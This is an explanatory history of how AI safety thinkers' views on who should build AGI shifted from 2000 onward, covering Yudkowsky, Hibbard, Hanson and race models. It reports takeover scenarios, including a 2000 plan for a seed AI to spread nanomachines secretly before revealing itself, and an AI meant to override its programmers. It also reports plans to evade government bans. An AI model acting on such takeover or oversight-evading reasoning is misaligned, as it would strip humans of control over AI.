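# Who should build AGI: how the views of AI safety thinkers have changed since 2000

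## The question, the kinds of institution and the evidence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Since about 2000, a loose group of researchers, writers and company founders has warned that building one could end in catastrophe, either because its makers fail to control it or because it gives too much power to whoever does control it. They have disagreed throughout about who should build it. At various times they have favoured a small nonprofit, an open-source project, a start-up, a national government or a partnership of governments, or have argued that nobody should build it until certain conditions are met.

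People use the terms in this debate loosely. Even AGI has several definitions, so two people who agree that a company should build it may have quite different systems in mind. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a nonprofit that tests AI models, collects several of these definitions. One from 1997, from work on international security, covers systems usable in essentially any phase of "industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from a research group, uses a stricter definition, under which AGI can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people at any level of expertise.

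The next step beyond AGI is superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human in nearly every field. The route usually proposed is an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in capability caused by AI systems designing better AI systems. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that beats people at all intellectual work will also beat them at designing its successor. A seed AI is a first system able to start that process by improving its own design. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), asked whether people could set up a seed AI so that humanity survives what follows, and pointed out that humans at least make the first move. Much of the argument since has been about which humans should make it.

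### Why the builder matters

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the case where alignment, meaning getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, turns out to be achievable. The first project to build AGI must then decide what the system is for by choosing a constitution or specification for it to follow. By default, the project's governing board settles unclear cases and can change the text. In a private company, that authority would rest with the chief executive or with the company's own governance, which ultimately means its largest shareholders.

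The builder might also gain power over everyone else. Forethought argues that a big enough intelligence explosion could give the first project a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. It says the project would then become a de facto world government unless others checked it quickly. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay on Bostrom's book, lists a similar claim as the second premise of the book's main argument, but in that premise the superintelligent agent itself holds the advantage.

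Historical examples are contested. Katja Grace ran an online reading group on Bostrom's book. In its session on this idea, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), participants offered the Spanish conquests in the Americas and the brief American monopoly on the atomic bomb as examples. Others replied that local allies and epidemic disease had helped the Spaniards, and that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry. Grace's point bears most on the choice of builder. She noted that the United States was already a large fraction of the world, so its monopoly is weak evidence of what a small group could do. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, added that a team with a billion-dollar budget could become a thousand times more productive and still be smaller than the world's militaries.

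Then there is care. Race dynamics are the pressure on competing developers to give up safety for speed, and Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put them into a small model. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If no team knows anyone's capability, its own included, the equilibrium is

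*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1.

If μ is 1, two teams that regard a rival's victory as no better than a disaster (*e* = 1) each settle on *s* = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams it is 80%. If the enmity is halved, two teams take full precautions, but five still run a 60% risk. Nobody has measured *e* or μ for real developers, so the percentages are only illustrations. Later writers took up the direction of the result, which is that teams take more care when there are fewer projects and less mutual fear. Armstrong and colleagues accordingly suggested encouraging teams to merge. They also found that adding teams lowers the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability counts for much more than risk-taking.

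How much each of these reasons matters depends on what one expects to happen. If nobody can make an AGI reliably pursue a chosen goal, the builder's caution matters far more than its goals. If alignment is easy, the main worry is whose instructions the system follows. If rivals catch up within months, no builder keeps a lasting advantage. Much of the disagreement about institutions seems to come from disagreement about these forecasts.

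### The candidate institutions

Eight answers recur: a nonprofit, an open-source project (which publishes its work for anyone to use and modify), a university, a company, a military, a national government, an international body, and nobody. The usual models for an international body are CERN, the physics laboratory that European states fund jointly, and Intelsat, the satellite consortium in which member countries held shares and voted roughly in proportion to their investment.

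Cost has done the most to narrow the list of institutions that could build AGI. Transformer's article *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that less than a decade ago a university group could train a language model on a handful of graphics processors, while a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2025), written in September 2024, estimated that a leading training run cost $10–100 million and projected that this would rise to $10–100 billion within a decade. At that price, universities, open-source groups and start-ups could not afford to train a leading model, leaving only the largest technology companies, their partners and states. The projection assumes that progress keeps depending on compute, the hardware and running time used in training, and Belfield grants that better algorithms or training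 spread over many sites would weaken it. An institution that cannot afford to train a model can still govern one, as when a nonprofit controls the company that trains it.

Secrecy protects a dangerous model from thieves but also hides it from the public. Belfield judges national projects the most secure and companies the least. But Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, notes that wartime secrecy limited oversight of the Manhattan Project. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed, and Harry Truman, as vice president, did not. The leaders of a military project today would also be tempted to hide it from overseers. An international body would find secrets harder to keep because its staff would come from many countries, and an open-source project gives up secrecy by design.

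A company is accountable to its shareholders and to the law of its host country, a nonprofit to its board and donors, and a government to its own citizens. Bostrom uses the limits of a government's accountability to argue against nationalisation. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so a project owned by the US government would exclude the other 95.8%. He instead proposes companies whose shares anyone in the world can buy, and compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality on which 1 means that one person owns everything. The national project scores about 0.96 and worldwide share ownership perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, a small gap that depends on Bostrom's rough estimate of the lower figure. He also treats a share and a vote as the same kind of thing, which a critic of corporate power would dispute.

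Motives are harder to identify, because every candidate has mixed ones. Companies need revenue and fear being overtaken. Governments and militaries want an advantage over other states, which may respond by racing or by threatening war. Universities let researchers choose their own questions but provide little of the hardware needed to build AGI.

Belfield tries to combine such considerations by ranking a private project, a national one and a US-led alliance with companies on seven properties. The alliance comes first on five of them (legitimacy, safety, avoiding rivalry, peacefulness and resistance to misuse) and last on feasibility. The private project comes first on feasibility and last on legitimacy, security and safety. These are one author's judgements, the properties are not weighted, and Belfield says that the field of AI governance has no consensus. The ranking also compares private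 projects, which already exist, with two hypothetical kinds. Bostrom noted in June 2025 that no national government or international organisation was publicly known to run a leading AGI effort.

People who answer "nobody" usually mean "nobody yet". A halt is a binding stop on building AGI or superintelligence until stated conditions are met, and one possible condition is that a new builder exists. A person can therefore consistently support a halt now and an international project later. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers ending a halt agreement once there is a single monitored global project, with everyone else still restricted, but warns that such a project could become powerful compared with any one member state.

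### Who will, who should, who must not

The sources often mix three questions: who will build AGI, who should build it, and who must not. An answer to the first is a forecast, an answer to the second is a preference, and an answer to the third is a veto. Someone can feel strongly about who must not build AGI without having a firm view on the other two questions.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes to both Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic the claim that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states such as China. This claim rules out certain builders but leaves open whether the democratic builder should be a company, an army or a ministry. Altman and Amodei run companies that are among the obvious candidates. A US congressional advisory commission shared their concern in 2024 but recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program"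 instead. In the race model above, the enmity term *e* expresses the same objection to certain builders as a number, and a team takes less care the more it dreads a rival's success.

Forecasts also shape which institution a thinker prefers. Forethought expects that if a private firm gets close to AGI first, its government will step in anyway, hastily and without foreign partners, and gives this as a reason to plan a government-led, multinational project in advance. Bostrom compares company ownership only with alternatives he considers realistic, and says a more inclusive arrangement would be better if it were attainable. A thinker who moves from favouring companies to favouring governments may therefore have changed their forecast but not their values.

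### Who counts as an AI safety thinker

A broad definition of an AI safety thinker includes anyone who has written or acted on the view that AGI could be catastrophic, even people who went on to found companies to build it. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a 2024 study by Ahmed and colleagues, describes a community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, rooted in effective altruism (a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good per dollar) and in the study of threats to human survival. *Whose Safety?* (2026) is hostile to that community and repeats an argument by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that its ideas descend in part from eugenics. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the field should include everyone working to reduce harm from AI, including bias and surveillance, because the boundary determines whom politicians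 treat as experts. The boundary also determines whose opinions on AGI are in the archive. Researchers who study present-day harms are mostly missing from it, although some have written about private concentrations of power.

It is harder to decide whether to include the founders of AI companies. Transformer accuses these companies of "safety-washing", meaning that they warn of catastrophe and then present themselves as the responsible party who must build AGI first. That could be a reasonable ground for leaving their founders out, but worrying about AGI and building it have never been clearly separate. The Singularity Institute, the nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 and that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, began with a plan to build AGI itself. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025)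 describes how Yudkowsky inspired a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind and helped connect the company with the investor Peter Thiel. Leaving out everyone who built AI would exclude some of the people whom the safety arguments influenced most.

### The evidence and its bias

The main sources for the early years are mailing lists and conferences. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the Singularitarian list to March 1999, the SL4 list to February 2000 and the annual Singularity Summits to 2006–2012. People joined because they were already strongly interested in the subject, and frequent posters wrote most of the text. The Singularitarian list carried a notice that Yudkowsky personally controlled it. These archives are good evidence of which arguments were circulating, but they don't reliably show how many people accepted them.

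Later surveys and interviews are small. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 specialists between March 2023 and February 2024. Some said that supporting the leading AGI companies had been a mistake that fed race dynamics. McLean chose people partly for variety and partly because they were easy to reach, and all of them already took AI risk seriously to some degree. Several criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available for an interview. McLean did not ask everyone about every topic, so more people may have agreed with a point than raised it.

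Lawsuits have made some private correspondence public. In July 2026 the programmer Simon Willison reproduced an email that Altman had sent to OpenAI's board in October 2022, which came out through Elon Musk's lawsuit. Altman wanted to release a small language model openly and soon, partly because doing so "helps discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models" and makes it harder for new ventures to raise money. Openness therefore had a competitive use, though outsiders tend to see it as generosity. Such emails are valuable evidence because their writers were not addressing the public, but lawyers pick exhibits to win cases, and companies that nobody has sued have released nothing comparable.

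Public statements come largely from people with a stake in the outcome. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides. Outside the companies, researchers, funders and developers often share offices, friends and donors; Transformer discloses that its own main funder is also a leading funder of AI safety work. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), drawing on the study by Ahmed and colleagues, warns that such a close network risks uniform thinking. People in it who agree may not have reached their views independently.

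Detailed comparison of institutions also came late. In December 2024, Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* found that nobody had yet analysed that question in enough detail, given its importance. For most of the period, thinkers' preferences have to be inferred from their plans, passing remarks and the organisations they founded. The periods below overlap because the views overlapped in time.

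| Period | Leading preference or dispute | A marker of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | A small nonprofit builds AGI itself | The Singularity Institute's founding, 2000 |
| 2006–2013 | A small team, an open-source project or a start-up | OpenCog, an open-source AGI project begun with a Singularity Institute grant, 2008 |
| 2009–2014 | Governments and militaries enter the analysis | The race model of Armstrong and colleagues, 2013 |
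| 2014–2019 | New companies, to keep AGI out of the wrong hands | OpenAI's founding, 2015 |
| 2017–2026 | Whether company charters and boards can be relied on | OpenAI's charter, 2018 |
| 2021–2026 | Nobody yet | *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, 2026 |
| 2023–2026 | A national government project, for and against | The US commission's "Manhattan Project-like" proposal, 2024 |
| 2023–2026 | An international project | The Intelsat-style plan from Forethought, 2026 |

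## 2000 to 2005: a small nonprofit plans to build AGI itself

On 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE*, told a mailing list that he had made a long planning document public. He wanted to start an AI industry through open-source AI development, with 2010 as the target date if work began soon. The document, *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), defined the Singularity as the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and proposed a nonprofit, the Singularity Institute, to help bring it about. He believed nobody had tried to sketch a complete path to it before.

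### The plan and its deadline

The date came from Yudkowsky's fear of nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things molecule by molecule. He guessed when each of several technologies would arrive at the current rate of progress if none of the others came first. He gave nanotechnology an even chance of arriving by about 2010, and thought AI would take until 2020 and copying human minds into computers until 2040. He expected nanotechnology to lead to wars that might kill everyone, and he saw the invention of better minds as the way out. AI therefore had to arrive about ten years early. He thought money and programmers could speed it up by that much, but that copying minds was too far behind. He wrote that people had too little time to be picky about what kind of Singularity they got, and he chose who should build AI mostly on the basis of speed.

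Yudkowsky argued that a mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding, so most of the labour had to come from outside. A few paid programmers would begin two open-source projects, a programming language called Flare and an AI framework called Aicore, and volunteers would test and extend them. Aicore's first commercial use would be only to help programmers write and debug software. He expected the savings to attract companies, because information technology made up half of American capital spending. Companies would write modules for their own fields, and their improvements would go back into the shared core. He compared this with the Web, where small teams wrote the basic protocols and everyone else supplied the content. Later versions of Aicore would learn to read and rewrite their own code. The Institute would then fund a more centralised project to turn the best version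 into a seed AI.

The plan ruled out a start-up because founding a company would take too long and would probably fail. Investors would also insist on a proprietary design, which would mean having ten paid developers, whereas an open project might have one paid developer and a thousand volunteers. And they would have to accept that profit was a side effect.

The last step would happen quietly. If the Institute's own computers were too weak, it would rent the best available hardware for a few days, for perhaps a couple of million dollars. Yudkowsky expected the AI to pass quickly through the human level and develop nanotechnology within hours or weeks. The AI would reveal itself only once it had spread enough tiny machines around the world to disable nuclear weapons and stop riots.

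The plan looked affordable. Yudkowsky estimated that the Institute could start with about $100,000, but would need $300,000 in hand to be sure of lasting three years. Around $10 million would pay for full development teams, and with $100 million to $1 billion or more, he thought the Institute would definitely reach the Singularity. He warned that even the orders of magnitude were guesses.

Governments appear in the plan mainly as an obstacle. Yudkowsky listed "no interference from politicians" among the conditions for an easy and safe path, along with supercomputer suppliers who either believed in the project or looked away. He had dropped an earlier idea of running the final AI across the Internet, largely because such a public project would attract regulation or protest. If American law became too obstructive, he thought the programmers should be ready to move to Australia or, if necessary,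 China. If there was a complete ban, they should be able to continue anonymously with encrypted code.

He also thought that whoever knew most about the AI should decide its goals. His worst fear was a board of donors who would lose their nerve at the last moment or demand unworkable rules like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. He called such decisions engineering questions and did not want a board, a vote of supporters or even a worldwide referendum to overrule the engineers. Openness would protect the engineers from their managers. The code would be public, the Institute would publish its accounts and salaries, and unhappy staff could leave with the code and start again elsewhere. These arrangements would give the public very little protection from the engineers.

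### From open source to a private team

When the Institute was founded in July 2000, Yudkowsky set aside much of the plan. In a note at the top of the document, he wrote that an AI industry might be unnecessary and that the Institute did not currently plan to work by open source. Instead, a private research team would design the seed AI in three stages. He changed the plan because he now understood seed AI better and thought building one might take fewer resources than he had first believed. He kept the old plan as a fallback in case the problem proved harder than expected.

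This change followed from a lower estimate of the work involved, so people could accept it without believing that openness was dangerous. But it weakened the plan's only check on the Institute's management, which was that engineers could threaten to leave with the code because it was public. In a private project, engineers would need some other basis for the right to take the code, and Yudkowsky offered none in his note.

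### Friendly AI and the case against regulation

By the middle of 2001, Yudkowsky's view of the main danger had changed as well. He now treated a badly designed AI as a threat to human survival in its own right. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described how to design what the Institute called Friendly AI, an AI whose goals stay benevolent as it improves itself. Yudkowsky said the founders had created the Institute because they believed Friendly AI was the best technological challenge to confront first, as success would help with every later danger, including nanotechnology. The Institute would run its own project and try to persuade other developers to adopt its ideas.

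He thought waiting would make things worse. More computing power lets less skilled teams build AGI, but it does not obviously reduce the skill needed to make it Friendly. With a great excess of hardware, crude methods such as simulated evolution might work as well as careful design, and a team that ignored Friendliness would finish first. He wrote that humanity might then survive ten leading projects, but not a hundred. Armstrong and colleagues later gave a similar warning about the number of teams, based on a model of an AI race.

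He opposed regulation partly because he expected the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to handle Friendliness well. Congress or a committee would instead impose whatever rules its members found plausible. He expected these to be absolute prohibitions in Asimov's style, which treat the AI as an enemy to restrain. He thought an AI much smarter than its makers would have to want to be Friendly, because nobody could safely assume that restraints would hold.

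Even a correct theory would be hard to write into law. An inspector can check whether a nanotechnological device encrypts its own blueprint, as one safety guideline of the time recommended, but can't easily check whether programmers deceived themselves when they explained their intentions to an AI. Yudkowsky compared such a law to one that requires programmers to write modular code, because those who don't understand the concept will write code that only looks modular. He conceded that a review board would do some good if at least one leading project was less competent than the board, but not enough to justify disrupting all the others. He preferred informal pressure from people who could judge how well a project was doing.

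The argument from talent relies on strong assumptions. People who are skilled at making an AI powerful may lack the skill to make it safe, or any interest in doing so, and a brilliant researcher may not have the final say over what an employer builds.

### Joy's call to give the technology up

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had gone much further than regulation and proposed "relinquishment: to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous", in a passage that Danaylov (2010) quotes in *Bill Joy At TED*. On this view, it hardly matters who would build such technologies, because nobody should. Joy had warned in an April 2000 cover story for *Wired* that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species, as Dixon (2000) reported in *Manifest Technology*. He thought the experience of the atomic scientists showed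 how a project can move beyond the control of the people who started it.

Other technologists objected within months. In May the futurist Max More called relinquishment unrealistic in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). In October the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that the technologies were inevitable, and asked for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead of relinquishment.

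Yudkowsky replied that humanity was not united enough to carry out Joy's proposal to give up AI, and that if it were, it could more easily end world hunger. The United States and most other countries might adopt a ban, he argued, but computing power would keep growing. AI would come within reach of countries that ignored the ban, then of smaller factions, and then of "a lone hacker in a basement". He said that anyone who hoped to halt the progress of computers worldwide should first try abolishing nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses. He also thought that a failed ban would do harm by pushing research out of public view, stopping ideas about Friendliness from spreading among academics, and giving the lead to groups that cared less about Friendliness.

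In 2000 Yudkowsky had advised his supporters to be ready to work abroad or underground if a government banned AI. He had therefore prepared to evade a ban himself before he predicted that other developers would, which is at least some evidence that he was right about their motives. Whether they would succeed depended on how much hardware an illegal project needed.

### Hibbard: the owners will choose the values

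Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin in Madison wrote the fullest criticism of the Institute's position. On 9 May 2003 he posted *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) to two mailing lists, SL4 and another devoted to AGI.

Hibbard argued that the corporations and governments that build the largest AIs will set those AIs' values, whatever their researchers may want. A corporation's AI will pursue profit, and a government's will pursue political and military power. He agreed that the breakthroughs would come from individuals, many of whom would want to serve humanity. But he thought their ideas would reach rich organisations, because some researchers would publish their work, some would sell it and some would do it for hire. A government might also seize the work and forbid publication, as he said had happened to cryptography in the 1970s. He expected the most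 powerful AIs to run on "the $5,000,000,000 computers owned by wealthy organizations" rather than the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks.

Hibbard wrote that people who already held power would understand what was coming and try to steer it to their own advantage. He said the public's usual defence against this is a broad political movement acting through elected government. He wanted an agency to monitor AI development and enforce rules on it, much as governments already regulate cars, household chemicals and pollution.

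Two of his more technical objections led to the same concern. The Institute's guidelines used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without rigorous definitions, so the programmers or the AI would have to decide what they meant. Its full definition of Friendliness required the AI to know most humans in depth, which only a superintelligence could do, so somebody had to choose the values that would guide the AI's learning until it became superintelligent. Hibbard expected wealthy organisations to define the words and choose the values to suit themselves. He also thought the Institute's theory of intelligence was incomplete because it relied on Bayesian reasoning (updating beliefs by the rules of probability), while he held that reasoning grows out of sensory experience and learning from reward.

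Part of Hibbard's complaint was that the Institute had contempt for ordinary people and the democratic process. He said the dispute reminded him of arguing with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s, and wrote that movements claiming to serve humanity while despising actual humans always cause misery when they gain power.

### Fast or gradual takeoff

Yudkowsky's first answer survives in *Re* (Hibbard, 2003), a message of 11 May that quotes and responds to it. Yudkowsky said that history also showed the danger of trusting the good intentions and competence of governments. He then listed and rejected six assumptions that he believed lay behind Hibbard's politics. They included the assumptions that an AI's power is proportional to its computing resources, that everyone has much the same theory to work with, that AIs improve gradually with no "first" one pulling ahead, and that government workers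 can look at a design and tell whether it is safe.

Hibbard denied holding several of these views but defended others. He said powerful organisations would obtain any essential algorithm, because no important algorithm had ever stayed secret for long. He added that governments already inspected nuclear power stations, even though this was not simple. He conceded that regulation could not guarantee safety, but insisted that without it an unsafe AI was certain.

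Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher with his own AGI project called Novamente, tried to identify the real disagreement in remarks that Hibbard (2003) quoted in *RE* on 26 May. Goertzel wrote that some people expected a hard takeoff, in which one team has a radical insight and its AI then improves itself very fast. Others expected a soft takeoff, in which AI approaches human ability gradually and leaves time for regulation and careful peer review. The Institute's arguments suited a hard takeoff, while Hibbard's suited a soft one. Goertzel expected something in between, which he did not find very reassuring.

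Hibbard agreed that if the Singularity came too quickly for governments to react, nobody needed to worry about regulation because it would be too late. But he expected the first intelligent machines to be decades away, and the Singularity to come years or decades after them. In the meantime, he thought, frightened voters would demand action, and politicians would no more tolerate unregulated AI than unregulated nuclear power. He did not want rules straight away, because he thought they would do more harm than good at that stage of research.

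Hibbard also answered the objection that law-abiding projects would fall behind outlaws. He argued that outlaws would have to hide their computers, staff and network use, while a government could put enormous sums into a safe project (the federal budget was then about $2.3 trillion a year). He had less of an answer for countries that refused to regulate, which he called a disturbing problem. He hoped that democracies, being richer, would build AGI first.

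Goertzel's diagnosis explains much of the two men's disagreement, but knowing the speed of takeoff would not settle all of it. A slow takeoff would give regulators time but would not make an AI's goals any easier to inspect. A fast takeoff might still begin in a corporate or military laboratory, and Hibbard's worry about the owner's values would then be more urgent because nobody would have time to correct them.

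### One enforceable regulation

On the same day, Yudkowsky issued a challenge to name "one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable", that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity if a government tried to enforce it. He said every previous advocate of regulation had failed this challenge. Hibbard (2003) replied with a draft in *Re* on 29 May, and admitted that he had no practical experience of law or politics.

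His rule covered any machine that learns and can perform at least a set number of mathematical operations per second, perhaps 10¹⁵. Such a machine had to have human happiness as its only initial reinforcement value, meaning the thing it learns to seek. Experts in human behaviour would train a program to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and this program would supply the reward. People could apply for exemptions for harmless learning systems above the limit, subject to inspection.

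Hibbard offered two ways to enforce the rule. Under the stricter one, only a government project resembling the Manhattan Project could develop learning machines above the limit. The project could contain several competing designs, and the National Academies of Engineering and Science would oversee reviews of them. To catch outlaws, he proposed controls on hardware, since a small number of factories make the chips used everywhere. Manufacturers would build a control into every chip faster than *N* divided by 1,000 or 10,000, so that large clusters of these chips would stop working on closely linked problems without an inspection certificate. The government could also restrict sales of the fastest chips to inspected computing centres. Police would recruit informers, since an ambitious project needs many people and people fall out. Treaties would ban military use of such machines, and an international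 body like the International Atomic Energy Agency would coordinate inspections.

The looser version would allow licensed private projects alongside the government's. Inspectors would work within the design teams, and the designers would have to convince them that each design complied.

He listed developments that could defeat either version. A new technology such as quantum computing might let anyone with $100 million build a vastly faster machine. A project like Novamente might reach human-level intelligence with 10¹¹ operations per second, far below the limit. Or Saddam Hussein might buy a million PlayStation 2 consoles and hire gifted designers to work in a remote part of Kazakhstan.

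This was a serious answer to the demand for something enforceable. An inspector could apply the concrete hardware rules without understanding how the AI thinks. The requirement about happiness is much weaker. Yudkowsky later mocked it by imagining an AI that fills the universe with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would surely recognise a human emotion at least as well as people do. His reply addresses only part of the worry, because a system may know what people feel and still pursue whatever its training rewarded.

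The stricter version is also in tension with Hibbard's claim, three days earlier, that prohibiting AI was technically impossible because nobody could stop people from building outlaw systems as the technology matured. A government monopoly would require almost the same prohibition for everyone outside the government. Hibbard thought this was feasible because the government would have to enforce it only until it had its own safe AI.

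### An answer meant for any builder

The Institute had another answer to the question of who should be in charge. Yudkowsky had replied to the objection "Who are you to decide?" in 2001 with "Absolutely nobody!" He argued that a good enough Friendly AI would find and correct its programmers' mistakes, including moral ones, and would not obey them any more than it obeyed anyone else.

In 2004 he developed this into Coherent Extrapolated Volition, which critics also called Collective Volition. A powerful program would first predict what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be (the "extrapolated" part). It would then act on the wishes that agreed with one another (the "coherent" part).

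One stated aim was to give people no reason to fight over the program that starts the process. If a Californian charity and a Chinese ministry each carried out the procedure correctly, both should get the same result, because the input is humanity's wishes and not the builder's. Although the builder's competence would still matter a great deal, its politics would matter much less. This would weaken the case for racing to build AGI before a rival does, provided each side trusted the other to follow the procedure. But the builder would still make some important choices, such as whose wishes to include, how to predict them and whether to use the scheme at all.

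Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, found the scheme clearer than the earlier guidelines but objected that it still ignored politics before the Singularity. He took it to imply that AI would be Friendly only if the Institute built it first, and he found it hard to imagine the Institute beating Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense and the Japanese government. He added that if the program found that humanity's wishes did not converge, it might not create a superintelligence, but others still could. He also repeated his earlier complaint that nobody had said what values would guide the system while it was still learning.

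Hibbard also predicted that even if a project won the race, the US government would take it over and threaten its staff with prison if they continued or published. He cited George Davida, an engineering professor in Milwaukee who was treated this way when he tried to patent an encryption device in 1977. But as Hibbard acknowledged, researchers went on to publish a great deal of work on cryptography, and the government more or less gave up trying to suppress it. Still, the government might find it easier to control a single laboratory and its computers than to contain an idea.

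In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hibbard asked bluntly in May 2006 whether the Institute intended to build AI before anyone else and take over the world before governments had time to react (Hibbard, 2006). If not, he asked, how would anyone enforce its design without government action? The plan of January 2000 had come close to proposing such a takeover, using a rented supercomputer and tiny machines that would spread in secret, although the AI would hold the power and not the Institute.

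### What depended on AGI being cheap

The Institute's hope of building AGI itself depended mainly on the cost being low. Yudkowsky's highest estimate in 2000 was a billion dollars or more, and within months he expected to need fewer resources. Hibbard's forecast of five-billion-dollar computers was closer to what leading AI systems later cost.

The brightest researchers could lead the field only if talent also mattered more than money. Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that if differences in funding came to outweigh differences in ability, humanity's safety would depend on how widely AI developers had accepted a workable theory of Friendliness. Hibbard asked why the people supplying the money would accept a theory that did not serve their interests.

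The argument that no ban could hold depended only partly on AGI being cheap to build. If AGI needs a conspicuous amount of equipment, a hacker could not build it unnoticed in a basement, but any government rich enough to pay for it could still defy a ban. Costs could also fall far enough for the hacker to build it, so a ban that delayed the first AGI might fail later. The Institute, renamed MIRI, nevertheless eventually came to favour a halt.

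Hibbard's argument depended on AGI being expensive to build. His inspectors could find a large computing centre, but they could not find a clever program running on ordinary machines, as his own example of Novamente shows. His claim about owners would still partly hold if AGI were cheap to build, since rich organisations can buy or seize ideas, but those organisations would then have many small competitors.

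Even if an AI costs five billion dollars to build, government inspectors and its owners still face the same problem of verifying its goals. Coherent Extrapolated Volition does not require cheap AGI either, but a high price changes who has to be persuaded to adopt the scheme. The founders of a small charity could decide to adopt it themselves. A company or defence ministry that had spent billions would have to give up control of what it had bought, and the main inducement was that its rivals would have less reason to fight over the machine.

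## 2006 to 2013: small team, open-source project or start-up

In 2003 Goertzel had traced the quarrel between Yudkowsky and Hibbard to how fast each expected AI to improve. Late in 2008 Yudkowsky argued about the same question with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on a blog they shared. MIRI later published their posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), in which "foom" means a sudden burst of self-improvement by one AI. If a small project could overtake the rest of the world this way, the outcome would depend almost entirely on who ran it. Hanson expected many AIs to improve together across a whole economy, which would make the character of any one builder matter much less.

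### Whether a small team could overtake the world

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It would spend millions on tools that help improve one another, keep the improvements to itself, and emerge only when its costs were low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. Engelbart's team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

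Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's inventions had not made his engineers much faster at producing the next ones, whereas an AI that redesigned itself would use each improvement to make the next. He also expected the gains to stay inside the project, because researchers built their AI programs so differently that one program could not use what another had learned. Hanson replied that every young technology has many different designs before standards settle, and that people who start from scratch alone rarely beat groups that share. He added that an AI would need vast knowledge about the world, and he did not believe a clever design could make up for the lack of it.

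Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about the size of the jump. Hanson took Yudkowsky to mean that an AI could grow more than twenty orders of magnitude more capable in about a week. Yudkowsky said it might take years to bring an AI to the critical point, and that his argument would still hold if the rapid phase then lasted two years. Hanson replied that people who noticed the AI after one year would then have another year to destroy it. A small team would therefore need secrecy as well as speed. Yudkowsky thought keeping a secret for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of.

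Hanson wanted ordinary companies to develop such technologies. He was thinking mainly of emulations, copies of human minds running on computers. He thought firms that sought profits for their shareholders and depended on one another would have little reason to treat the race as a war. But Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts, thought any American or Chinese president who understood the issues would nationalise a firm with a decisive lead in emulations.

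The Institute's plan alarmed Hanson for a related reason. Announcing that your AI will take over the world sounded to him like "a declaration of total war on the rest of the world". He thought the announcement might start a serious conflict even if the AI could not take over. Yudkowsky said the technology would give somebody the option of taking over, whatever anyone intended, and that he had designed Coherent Extrapolated Volition to give well-meaning projects less to fight about. Hanson objected that following humanity's extrapolated wishes was still Yudkowsky's choice, and that many people would see an AI that imposed that choice as an act of war.

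But Hanson conceded that he would grab unlimited power himself if it were available, no deal were possible, somebody else were about to grab it, and he thought he would use it better than they would. So if he had shared Yudkowsky's forecast, he might well have supported something like Yudkowsky's plan.

Hanson also asked whether "Friendly AI" was supposed to prevent the winning project from treating the losers badly or the AI from turning on its makers. Rival projects could reduce the danger from a selfish winner by merging, sharing information or buying shares in one another. Yudkowsky said at once that he was mainly worried about the AI itself. Shares in a rival would not help with that danger, because they would be worthless if the rival's AI killed everyone. Yudkowsky thought good intentions were common and easy to have, and that a safe team was one that understood how a single misstep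 could be fatal.

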